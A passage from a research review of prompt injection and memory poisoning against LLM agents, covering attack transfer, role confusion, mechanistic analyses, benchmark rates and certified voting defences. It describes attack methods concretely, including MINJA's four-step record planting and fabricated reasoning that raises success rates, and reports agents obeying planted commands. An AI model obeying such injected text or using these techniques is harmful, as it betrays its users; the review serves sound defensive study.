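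The study by Dziemian and colleagues also doesn't show whether it matters how closely a harmful action relates to the agent's current job. All the harmful actions were related to that job, and the researchers left varying the degree of relatedness for later work. The templates suggest that most of a command's text can be generic, but the edits between versions adapted the text to the target action.

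Attacks transferred between models largely in one direction. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A switch with a threshold would produce this pattern. If each attack has a strength and each model a threshold, an attack that beats the highest threshold also beats the lower ones, but an attack that beats a low threshold may not beat a higher one. Perfect transfer would need a single scale of strength and no randomness, and neither condition holds exactly. Attacks often failed when rerun on the model they had originally worked on. Under a plain vote, the models would not differ, since every model was given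 the same honest texts. A prior could act as the threshold, but it would have to be a prior about whose instructions to follow, not about the answer.

That threshold seems to depend more on training than on general ability. Attack success rates correlated only weakly (−0.31) with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and with so few models this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on those questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more resistant. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability.

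### Text that sounds like the user

Labels in an agent's prompt mark which parts come from the user, which from a tool, and which from the model's own earlier reasoning. The model should obey the user's text and treat a tool's output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models distinguish these sources internally.

Researchers put identical passages of web text under each label and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal state. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave four open models real user messages labelled as tool output. The classifier still assigned these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, so the style of the text affected the models' internal state more than the label did.

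In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a private file in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They wrapped the same command in 212 framings, some of which claimed that the user had written it. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model represented the command as least like user text and 70% when it represented it as most like user text.

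The number of commands and what the command asked for stayed the same, so they can't explain the rise from 2% to 70%. In this experiment, closeness to the way users address a model matters, rather than closeness to the question, and a retriever's similarity score doesn't measure that. The evidence isn't fully causal, because the framings could also have affected the model in other ways.

Fabricated reasoning had an even clearer effect. Ordinary hidden commands succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one of the models tested as agents. Adding reasoning in the model's own style raised this to between 56% and 70%. In a related test with the text in the user's message, rewriting the reasoning in a different style while keeping its argument cut success from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones. This suggests that the models were not evaluating the text as evidence,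 since style mattered more than the quality of the argument.

### Does it behave like a switch?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, looked for the part of the network that determines whether a model obeys an injected command. In runs where the model was obeying, they replaced its internal state at one layer with the average state from runs where it had resisted. Across five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the replacement had almost no effect in the first 37% to 44% of layers. But at the most effective layer, in the last third of the network, it stopped the model from complying in 77% to 92% of cases.

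In the model studied most closely, a simple classifier could detect from the first layer onwards whether the prompt contained an attack. The model therefore had the information needed to recognise the attack, but often obeyed it anyway. For prompts that led to obedience on one run and resistance on another, the replacement raised the rate of resistance from 57% to 93%, so differences in wording can't account for the effect.

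But most of these commands were in the user's message. When Wen and colleagues placed them in retrieved content, the replacement stopped 43% of attacks, but so did a random change of the same size. They think the varied topics of the retrieved texts blurred the average. On two public collections of more varied attacks, the effect again peaked in the late layers but was only about 12%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IterInject*, directly studied commands in outside data, using 90 cases on one model, Qwen3.5-27B. The model was confident in its next step both when it obeyed and when it resisted, and uncertain mainly when it carried out only part of the command. This pattern is consistent with a threshold, but it doesn't rule out a weighted vote, which would also be most uncertain near a tie.

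An agent that switches to a planted instruction often still completes the user's task. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark for agents that work through a command line, a judge model labelled 26.3% of GPT-5's attacked runs as compromised. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of all attacked runs, so in at least 20.6% it completed the task and was also labelled compromised. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a step that the job required and carried it out with the other steps.

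### A command as a very heavy neighbour

A defender of the similarity view could reply that the switch is unnecessary. Everything in a prompt affects the output through attention, and a command may receive a lot of it, which would make the command an ordinary neighbour with a large weight. If a command weighed as much as 100 honest texts, 101 honest texts would outweigh it, and the counting limits would apply again with weights in place of votes.

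*Attention Tracker* (2024) found that during a successful injection, some of the model's attention moves from the user's instruction to the injected one. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, showed that attention can also identify the text responsible. Their method splits the context into pieces and scores each piece by the attention from the output to that piece's five most attended tokens. It repeats this on 30 random subsets of the context and averages the scores.

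Wang and colleagues planted three commands in contexts that averaged about 11,000 words. The attacks succeeded 57% to 86% of the time, depending on the type of command. After they removed the five highest-scoring pieces of text, success fell to between 1% and 3%. The same procedure cut the success rate of Zou and colleagues' false answers from 49% to 4%.

This shows that the attacks depended on a few heavily attended pieces, but not that those pieces acted as votes. Any text that influences the output must attract some attention, whether it supplies an answer or changes the task. The planted commands also told the model to give a particular wrong answer to a particular question, so they resembled false labels more than a command to delete a file would. Wang and colleagues couldn't see the attention in models such as GPT-5, so they used attention scores from a small Llama model instead. Removing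 the texts those scores picked out cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero, so the scores can identify a hostile text without measuring its weight in the model under attack.

Wang and colleagues also found that the highest attention on any one hostile token falls as more hostile texts support the same output. They proved an upper bound on this attention that also falls when the tokens have similar internal representations, and confirmed the fall with false answers in contexts of fixed length. A kernel average predicts the same fall, because each copy's share shrinks as copies are added, even though their combined share grows. The result therefore fits the similarity view but isn't evidence against the switch.

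Experiments that change attention directly are more informative. Chen and colleagues blocked attention to the command in layers 31 to 47, where successful attacks attracted the most attention. This reversed 9 of 28 successful attacks, compared with 4 for a set of earlier layers and 3 for later ones. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. In a graded version, they lowered the attention scores in the same layers by 10, which cuts a token's weight before normalisation by a factor of about 22,000. This stopped only 10 of the 28 attacks. Raising the scores by 10 made 15 of 32 failed attacks succeed. Attention in these layers matters, but in many cases even changes this large didn't alter the outcome, perhaps because the command had already influenced the model through other layers.

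In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) obtained a much larger effect by letting each attention head learn how far to turn down untrusted text, without changing the heads' original parameters. The highest success rate of commands written by a specially trained attacker fell from 97% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 99% to 1% on Llama-3.3-70B. On most tests with tools, the models remained about as good at the user's tasks, which still required reading the untrusted text.

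This strongly supports the idea that commands work through attention, but it is harder to reconcile with a single weight per text. If a command and a fact in the same web page shared one weight, lowering it enough to suppress the command should also have suppressed the fact. The learned settings could separate them because they differed between attention heads. Facts and commands therefore seem to affect the model partly through different routes, which fits a vote combined with a switch better than a vote alone. The separation is incomplete, since an attacker with access to the model's parameters could still break the protected model with about three times the computation.

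Two other papers also give reasons not to infer a text's influence from how much attention it receives. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) inserted a false name into a model's internal state rather than its prompt. Some attention heads attended to the true name in the prompt at least as strongly as before, but passed on the false one. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) compared three instructions meant to protect an automatic grader from commands in students' work. All three drew attention away from the command, but their effectiveness varied widely and didn't follow from how much attention the instructions received.

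### Repetition, position and relevance

The heavy-neighbour view can be tested without looking inside the model. If it is right, repeating a command should steadily increase its effect, because each copy adds weight, and a command close to the user's task should work better than a distant one.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) hid commands in scientific papers for a model to review. Its controlled test on Gemini 3 Flash varied the number of copies of the command, their place in the paper and their wording. Adding copies didn't reliably make the commands more successful. Commands at the bottom of the paper worked much better than those higher up. Wording had the largest effect, and the strongest wording almost decided the outcome by itself. The advantage of the bottom position resembles the position bias that Cho and colleagues found for ordinary examples, so a weighted vote could explain it. The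 weak effect of repetition is harder to explain this way, especially since Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a factual claim strongly affected which side models believed.

The evidence on relevance is less direct. *TopicAttack* (2025) is based on the idea that a model is more likely to follow a command if the planted text leads up to it gradually from the page's own subject. Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often in banking and workplace-chat tasks than in travel and office tasks. They suggest that the attacker's requests in the first two looked more like things a user would ask for, but the settings also differed in many other ways.

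*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) changed the user's request instead. On a simulated networking site, the request either named the part of the site to use or gave only the goal. Naming the part generally made attacks less successful, but in the "About" section of profiles it raised their success rate from 52% to 59%. A command's closeness to the request therefore doesn't have a simple effect on whether the agent obeys it. A cleaner test would keep the command and its position the same, vary how closely it relates to the user's task, and separately add honest texts one at a time. If the command is only a neighbour with a large weight, enough honest texts should outweigh it.

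### Newer tests and what they count

More recent benchmarks give higher success rates than the contest, but they count different things.

| Test | What the rate counts | Range or result |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, contest | All human attempts in which the agent took the harmful action and hid it | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Dziemian and colleagues, reruns | Repeats of 2,679 attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 53% (Qwen3 VL) |
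| Nguyen and colleagues | Attacked runs that a judge model labelled as compromised | 3.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 41.9% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |
| Chen and colleagues | Pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal for which some revision of the command worked | 17.5% (GLM-5.1) to 47.8% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
| Shilov and colleagues | New attacker goals achieved by a model trained to attack the target | 36% (GPT-5.6-Luna) |

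*INFUSE* covers 40 long tasks, 56 attack scenarios and 19 models. On average, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time by the judge model's labels and 15.4% by automatic checks for concrete damage, such as a stolen file. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but only because a spending cap cut its runs short. GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 tied for the next lowest at 8.4%, and GPT-5.4 was at 12.6%. Models explicitly refused in at most 1% of runs, so most of the failed attacks failed without a refusal.

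The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 cases in which an attack had succeeded and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model, task and attack. Only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of the others may have failed by chance on the second try, as some attacks did in the contest's reruns.

Testing a model only against fixed attacks can make it look safer than it is. The standard commands in InjecAgent, an older benchmark, never worked on GPT-5.6-Luna or on an unprotected GPT-OSS-20B. Commands written by specially trained attacker models succeeded up to 36% of the time on GPT-5.6-Luna and up to 97% on GPT-OSS-20B. In both cases the attacker changed the wording rather than the number of texts, as the switch would lead us to expect.

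A model's ranking on one safety benchmark may not predict its ranking on another. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found no sign that the rankings agreed. Only part of that comparison concerned injection, so some disagreement was to be expected. All the models in the table are also older than the strongest models of late 2026.

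### Many reads

Even if each hostile text has a small chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds can be large when an agent reads many. If each succeeds with probability $h$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is $1-(1-h)^n$. For example, if $h$ is 1%, the chance that at least one of 50 hostile texts succeeds is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39%.

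| Hostile texts read | $h$ = 0.1% | $h$ = 1% | $h$ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

Each new command an agent reads is another chance for it to obey one, so the risk grows with the number of commands. Under a majority vote, the risk doesn't build up this way if the margin is wide. If an agent answers 50 questions, and each list of five texts contains four right answers and one false one, the false text loses all 50 votes.

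The weakest assumption is that the reads are independent. In the contest's reruns, attacks that had once worked on a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model again at least half the time, so some commands are far more dangerous than others. Suppose 2% of commands work half the time and the rest never work. The average is still 1% per read, and an agent that reads 50 different commands still faces a risk of about 39%. This is roughly the situation of an agent that reads pages by many different attackers. The risk is only about 2% if the agent reads the same command 50 times, which is closer to what happens when it keeps returning to a single poisoned file.

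*INFUSE* doesn't settle how fast the risk grows. Models that took more steps on the unattacked tasks tended to have higher attack rates, with a correlation of about 0.5, but within each model the length of a run made no difference. However, longer runs in this benchmark didn't contain more planted commands.

The calculation also counts only hostile texts, which are a small share of what most agents read. Google's search of the public web, described earlier, found few malicious commands. If one text in 10,000 is hostile, an agent has to read about 500,000 texts to encounter 50 hostile ones. A single user's assistant may never read that many, but a product with a million users could within a day.

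## Poisoned memories that agents reuse

Agents that reuse records of past tasks as worked examples come closest to nearest-neighbour prediction, because each record pairs a request with what the agent did, just as a training example pairs a position with a label. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) note in *AgentPoison* that these agents typically use the same encoder for new and stored requests. The search therefore compares new requests with stored ones.

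Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested whether agents follow the records they retrieve. They used an agent that answers questions about medical records (k = 4), one that detects network attacks (k = 3) and one that plans a car's path (k = 1). The more closely a retrieved request resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This alone is weak evidence that agents follow the records, because similar requests usually call for similar answers. They also ran the driving agent with the same retrieved requests but replaced its own stored outputs with correct ones. The agent did better from the start, so the stored outputs, which serve as labels, do affect what it does.

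The match with nearest-neighbour inference isn't perfect, though. Xiong and colleagues found that the agents hardly followed some records even when the requests were very similar.

### A trigger with no honest neighbours

Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can write records directly into the memory. They search for a trigger phrase that moves any request containing it into a tight cluster, far from all ordinary requests. The planted records contain the same phrase, so they lie in that cluster too. Unlike the hubs described earlier, which are near many requests, these records affect only requests that contain the phrase. The attacker doesn't need to outnumber a request's ordinary neighbours, because the trigger moves the request away from them.

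The attack needed very few records. Chen and colleagues planted 20 among 23,000 in a driving agent's memory and two among about 700 in a medical agent's. On average across three agents, requests with the trigger retrieved planted records 81.2% of the time, and accuracy on other requests fell by only 0.74 points. The medical agent originally had only four records, and almost every attack the researchers tried worked on a memory that small, so they added 700 unpoisoned records to make the test harder. This fits the prediction that thin coverage makes poisoning easier.

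The attack had its intended final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6% of cases, but this figure is hard to interpret because the measure probably includes many ordinary mistakes. On a question-answering task, a rival attack scored 44.4% on the same measure although its records reached the agent only 2.8% of the time. That agent got about 40% of questions wrong with no attack.

### Planting records by asking questions

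MINJA, the attack by an ordinary user of a shared memory that Dong and colleagues designed, needs no write access. It works in four steps:

1. The attacker asks a normal question about the victim, such as a particular patient, and adds a note with a false reason for using another patient's data.
2. The agent accepts the reason, and its reasoning goes into memory together with the question.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter note. The search now returns the earlier bad records as examples, so the agent needs less prompting.
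4. After several rounds the note is gone, and the stored question looks like any other.

Across medical, shopping and general-knowledge agents, the attack produced the intended bad record 98.2% of the time and the attacker's reasoning on 76.8% of later questions about the victim. Conditions were close to ideal for the attacker, since the memories began with four records or none. Honest users' requests also never mentioned the victim, so the honest records nearest to a question about the victim were about someone or something else.

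Dong and colleagues then varied the number of honest requests while holding the number of attack queries fixed.

| Agent and data | 25 honest requests | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical agent, MIMIC-III | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| Medical agent, eICU | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| Shopping agent, Webshop | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

Honest requests diluted the whole store about equally in all three cases, but the attack weakened substantially only on MIMIC-III. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in MIMIC-III are short and phrased alike for every patient, so honest records about other patients cluster around the victim's question. If so, the local share of poison fell on MIMIC-III and stayed high elsewhere, as the first prediction requires. Part of the fall occurred because the agent also produced fewer bad records on MIMIC-III as honest requests increased.

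Other users were mostly unaffected. Performance on requests that didn't mention the victim fell by less than two points on average, except on the general-knowledge questions, where it fell by ten. The memory for those questions held only about 30 unpoisoned records. With so few, poisoned records can be among the nearest neighbours even when they are far from the request. On average, 3.2 of the five retrieved records were unpoisoned.

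### When honest records are already there

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, retested MINJA on a medical agent whose memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the victim. They tried 50 wordings of the false note on a single pair of patients.

| Legitimate records | Attack queries | Records retrieved (k) | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
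|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Two unpoisoned records about the right patient were apparently enough to defeat most of the attacks. A majority vote among the three nearest neighbours explains this if those two ranked first, because only one poisoned record could then be in the vote. It also explains why doubling the number of attack queries changed nothing, since the vote still had room for only one poisoned record.

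The margin bound doesn't guarantee this result. A unanimous vote of three is certain to survive only one poisoned record, and the attacker planted at least two. The bound assumes that the attacker can put records closer to the question than the honest ones, which was difficult here. The agent compared requests by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another. In the examples Sunil and colleagues print, the attack queries still contain a note, which increases their edit distance from a plain question. With MINJA's fully shortened queries and an embedding search, the honest records might not have come first.

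Retrieving more records helped the attacker, whereas retrieving more documents helped the defender in Zou and colleagues' experiments. A vote among the retrieved texts could explain both results, because a longer list adds clean texts if the planted ones rank first and planted texts if the clean ones do. *MemPoison* shows both effects in one experiment with five planted records. The attack became more successful as k rose to five and less successful after that, when every further record was clean.

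At k = 10, the list could hold all six legitimate records and all four from the attacker. The attack loses six to four if every legitimate record counts as a vote for using the right patient's data, but wins four to two if only the two about the victim count. The measured rates of 38% and 27% lie between these outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show which records count. Sunil and colleagues expect that a hospital's millions of records would make the attack very hard. On the local-share account, however, records about other patients help only if they lie close to the victim's question, so a patient with no history would still be exposed.

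### Commands that outlast the session

An attacker can poison an agent's memory without being a user of the agent. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent poisoned emails to personal assistants with five memory designs. The assistants stored about 98% of the payloads, and about 60% later took effect.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed such text through storage, retrieval and later behaviour. Their benchmark has 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. They added one command to a tool's output, usually in the first session, and did not tamper with any later session. Each session started with a fresh prompt, so the command could affect later tasks only through memory. They also used a language model to rewrite the commands to suit each memory system, using feedback from practice runs.

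The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Luna with these improved commands. The last column comes from a harder test, in which tasks from different fields alternated and the memory already held about 48 unrelated conversations.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the command | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks on which the agent obeyed | Obeyed in the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 98% | 93% | 44% | 4.7% |
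| Graphiti (graph of facts) | 100% | 31% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Letta (permanent core plus search) | 96% | 72% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 77% | 72% | 21% | 2.6% |
| Memora (facts linked to full episodes) | 99% | 93% | 30% | 5.3% |

Nearly all the systems stored the command, so most of the variation arose after storage. A-MEM returns notes that can keep much of a session's text, and Memora can follow a link from a harmless fact to the whole episode it came from. Graphiti also keeps the episode, but it returns only short statements of fact, which often leave out the command. It had the lowest rate of obedience with each of the four models that Yang and colleagues tested.

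These commands worked more often from memory than when the agent first read them. With A-MEM, the agent obeyed in 19% of the sessions where the command first appeared and on 44% of later tasks. Much of the difference is probably because the commands were selected in practice runs for their later effect, since the original versions worked better at first reading. But storage may also make a command more convincing, because an agent that records an outsider's instruction as a user's preference removes the evidence of where it came from.

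### Why eager agents are easier to exploit

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that handle memory differently, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. Its benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases in six classes of attack. In the table, "used" is the fraction of stored items that affected the agent's behaviour in a follow-up session.

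| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that waits for the user to say yes | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Claim repeated so that a summary keeps it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact or policy | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
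| Task that becomes a reusable skill | Not supported | Not supported | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class and then averaging gives the chance that an attack succeeds from start to finish, about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, and it condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters, which gives an attacker more chances to get text stored. It also copies its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only if it calls a search tool.

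Saving more notes and always having them at hand makes HERMES vulnerable, but these habits can also help an agent do better on long projects. Dash and colleagues tested only two agents, which differ in other ways too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of saving notes eagerly from that of reading them automatically.

The nearest-neighbour argument also doesn't apply to this kind of memory, because the agent reads it automatically. If the agent reads the same notes whatever the request, the poisoned text doesn't need to resemble any request, and it can affect unrelated ones. Letta also reads its permanent core whatever the request. In Yang and colleagues' mixed sequences of up to 60 tasks, the other four systems obeyed the command less often over time, while Letta's rate stayed at about 15%.

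### Examples and commands in the same memory

A false record of a past success serves as an example, adding one vote for a particular way of doing a task. Honest records of similar tasks can outvote it. *MemoryGraft* (2025) plants such records and measures the poisoned fraction of everything the agent retrieves, which is the local share of poisoned records averaged over retrievals. For a stored command, what matters is how likely the agent is to obey the command each time it reads it.

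HERMES saved false records about as readily as commands, but it used only 35% of the false records, compared with 86% to 93% of the commands. The difference was less clear on OpenClaw.

In Yang and colleagues' harder test, filling the memory with honest conversations lowered retrieval of the command by more than 30 points for A-MEM and Memora. Once the agent had retrieved the command, though, the chance of obeying it stayed at just over 10%. The switch described in the last section would predict that honest records don't weaken a command already in the prompt. But these conversations were about other subjects, so they may not have counted as votes against the command anyway.

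MINJA's records are worked examples, but like some poisoned documents, each makes a claim that gives the agent a reason to disregard older records, in this case that the patient's data has moved. In documents, claims of this kind outweighed several honest texts. But in Sunil and colleagues' retest, Llama never used the wrong patient's data at k = 3, even though it accepted nearly all the attack queries, so the honest examples apparently had more influence than the poisoned ones.

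### When a misled action becomes a neighbour

The bounds on poisoning assume a fixed set of examples, but an agent adds new records to its own memory. A poisoned record can mislead the agent on a similar task, and the agent may then save the result as another example. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for undetected attacks, where the agent stores harmful actions as successes.

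The loop can start without an attacker. Xiong and colleagues compared agents that saved every task they did, agents that kept a fixed memory, and agents that saved only correct results.

| Agent | Saves everything | Fixed memory | Saves only correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | 13.0% | 16.9% | 38.9% |
| Driving | 32.5% | 40.5% | 50.9% |
| Network attacks | 60.0% | 60.3% | 63.3% |

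The medical agent that saved everything ended with 24 times its initial number of records and did worse than if it had saved none. For the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues also compared each version with one that retrieved the same records but with error-free outputs. The gap between them closed when the agent saved only correct results and widened over time when it saved everything, so its own errors seem to have accumulated.

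Deleting the original record may not stop an agent from relearning an error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studies agents that distil general rules from past tasks. A faulty rule shapes what the agent does, and the agent may later infer the same rule from the record of those actions. Agents that discarded their rules after each task did better than agents that kept them in all four comparisons. On simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its rules and 26.7% when it kept them. These results are consistent with agents relearning faulty rules, but saved rules could also do harm by being applied to the wrong tasks.

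A certificate can remain valid despite this growth as long as the agent gets every request right, because each correct result adds an honest record. But if the agent gets a request with a small margin wrong and saves the result, the memory contains more poisoned records than the attacker planted, and the margins of nearby requests shrink. Poison could spread this way from a thinly covered subject to a better covered one. This follows from the voting rule, but none of these studies tested it on an agent.

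### A simple growth model

Suppose that each poisoned record leads on average to R new ones before it stops having any effect. A rough breakdown is

$$R=n\,a\,s,$$

where $n$ is the number of later tasks that retrieve the record, $a$ is the fraction of those tasks on which it misleads the agent, and $s$ is the fraction of misled results that the agent saves. If several poisoned records mislead the agent together, they share the credit for the new one. With $n=10$, $a=0.2$ and $s=0.65$, R is 1.3. If a check on results cuts $s$ to 0.1, R falls to 0.2.

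Starting from one record, round $t$ produces $R^t$ new ones on average.

| R | New records in round ten | All records after ten rounds, including the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 1.3 | 13.8 | 56 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,047 |

At R = 1.3, the tenth round is about 14 times as large as the first planting. When R is below 1, the spread dies out after an average of $1/(1-R)$ records in total, but those records stay in the memory until someone removes them.

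R won't stay constant in practice. Under a majority vote, $a$ is close to zero while most of the neighbours are clean records, and it jumps once most are poisoned. So R could be far below 1 in one part of a memory and above 1 in another. Growth must also slow eventually, because a poisoned record has no further effect on a request whose neighbours are all poisoned already, and each new poisoned record needs a new task.

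None of these studies measured R, but MINJA's results give a sense of the factors that determine it. The medical agent normally saves every result, so $s$ is 1, and the attack misled it on 57% of the victim's questions with MIMIC-III and 90% with eICU. Each test used thirty such questions, which would have added about 17 or 27 bad records with no further work by the attacker. Dong and colleagues chose that number, but a real patient might prompt two questions or two hundred, so R depends on how people use the system as well as on the attack. The shopping agent saves only purchases that satisfy the user, and someone who receives the wrong item will probably complain, so $s$ could be close to zero for that agent.

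MemoryDojo comes closest to measuring R. Yang and colleagues recorded whether the poison an agent retrieved was written in the first infected session or later. With the improved commands, later records appeared in 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved any poison, depending on the memory system. So poison does reproduce, but this share isn't R, because one later record retrieved twenty times counts as much as twenty retrieved once each. In the long mixed sequences, retrieval of poison mostly fell over time, so poisoned records probably weren't multiplying faster than honest ones, although their number could still have been rising.

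To measure R, researchers would have to log which records the agent read before each task, repeat the task without the poisoned records, and count the new bad records that appear only when the poisoned ones are present. Wang and colleagues already treat reading a faulty rule, producing a new one and saving it as separate steps, and they stress that the number of bad records need not grow.

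## Defences that make the system take a vote

The experiments so far give little reason to trust a language model to count its sources. One text that dismisses the others can outweigh five unpoisoned ones, and a command can control the output without any votes. Developers can instead have the model read the retrieved texts separately and have software combine its answers by a fixed rule. This makes the second premise of the nearest-neighbour argument true by design, so the limits on poisoning can apply to the system even if they don't apply to the model inside it.

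Reading each text separately also limits what a planted text can do. A post claiming that the 30-day return period is out of date can't discredit the help page if the model never sees the two together. A planted command can control only the answer drawn from its own text, and each answer counts as one vote.

### One answer from each group

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to free text in a system called RobustRAG. The system splits the k retrieved texts into groups of consecutively ranked texts, with one text per group by default. The model then answers the question from each group alone or outputs "I don't know".

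Votes in free text are hard to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". Counting only exact matches can help the attacker. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), which presents a defence for agents' memories, tested an attack on 15 questions about an invented company's policies. The attacker's answer won 93% of the time when software counted identical strings, but 13% of the time when a judge model sorted the same answers into correct, malicious and neither. The false claim was worded the same way each time, while the honest runs all worded "I don't know" differently.

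RobustRAG has two ways of combining the answers. Keyword voting works as follows:

1. The software extracts the keywords from each group's answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer.
2. It drops keywords that appear in too few answers. The threshold is $\min(\alpha n,\beta)$, where $n$ is the number of groups that gave an answer and α and β are settings.
3. The model answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing any of the texts.

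Next-token voting builds an answer one token at a time. At each step, the model predicts the next token from each group separately, and the software adds up the probabilities. If the top token leads the runner-up by more than a threshold η, the software uses it. Otherwise, it uses the token that the model predicts from parametric memory alone, with no retrieved text.

### A certificate for ten texts and two poisons

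Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole system and can place a limited number of texts at any rank. If the attacker plants two texts in a list of ten, those texts push out the two lowest-ranked honest texts and leave the other eight unchanged.

Suppose seven of the ten honest texts give 30 days, one gives 14 days and two give no period. If two planted texts replace the two lowest-ranked texts, and both of those give 30 days, the honest texts that remain cast five votes for 30 days and one for 14. The attacker does best by backing 14 days, which then loses by five votes to three. In general, the answer is safe if its lead among the remaining honest texts is larger than the number of planted texts, and here the lead is four. Jia and colleagues' margin theorem gives the same result, since the original margin of six is large enough to withstand two changes.

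The new certificate also uses the order of the texts, so it sometimes covers more cases. Suppose five texts give 30 days, one gives 14 and four give no answer, including the two lowest-ranked. The margin is four, so the margin theorem guarantees safety against only one poisoned text. But two planted texts would displace only the two lowest-ranked, so 30 days would still win five to three even if both planted texts gave 14.

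In the first example, keyword voting with α = 0.4 and β = 4 has a threshold of 3.2, because six honest texts and two planted ones give an answer. A new word from the attacker appears at most twice and "14" at most three times, so both fall below the threshold, while "30" appears at least five times and passes. The model therefore receives the same keywords whatever the planted texts contain. Where an attacker could determine whether some borderline words pass, the certification program tries every combination of those words and records the worst answer.

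In next-token voting, each planted text can add at most 1 to a token's total. With two planted texts, the leading token is safe if its lead among the other texts is more than η + 2 at every step. If η is large enough, a small lead can also be safe, because the attacker can't stop the system from falling back on parametric memory.

Certification requires the unpoisoned texts and the correct answer. A developer can therefore use it to measure how many test questions are safe, but not to check whether an answer given to a user is safe.

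### Clean and certified accuracy

Xiang and colleagues tested the system on pages found by Google Search, with 100 questions per dataset and 50 biographies to write. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B with ten texts. The certified figures show the performance the proof guarantees against any one planted text.

| Task | No defence, clean | Keyword voting, clean | Keyword voting, certified | Next-token voting, clean | Next-token voting, certified |
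|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA (news questions) | 61% | 64% | 34% | 61% | 31% |
| Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% | 53% | 36% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 70.6 | 38.8 |

On short questions, voting lowered clean accuracy by at most four points, but certified accuracy was only about half to two-thirds of clean accuracy. On a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, where the software could count votes directly, clean accuracy was 78% and certified accuracy was 69%. Free-text answers therefore seem to weaken the guarantee considerably, although multiple-choice questions are also easier.

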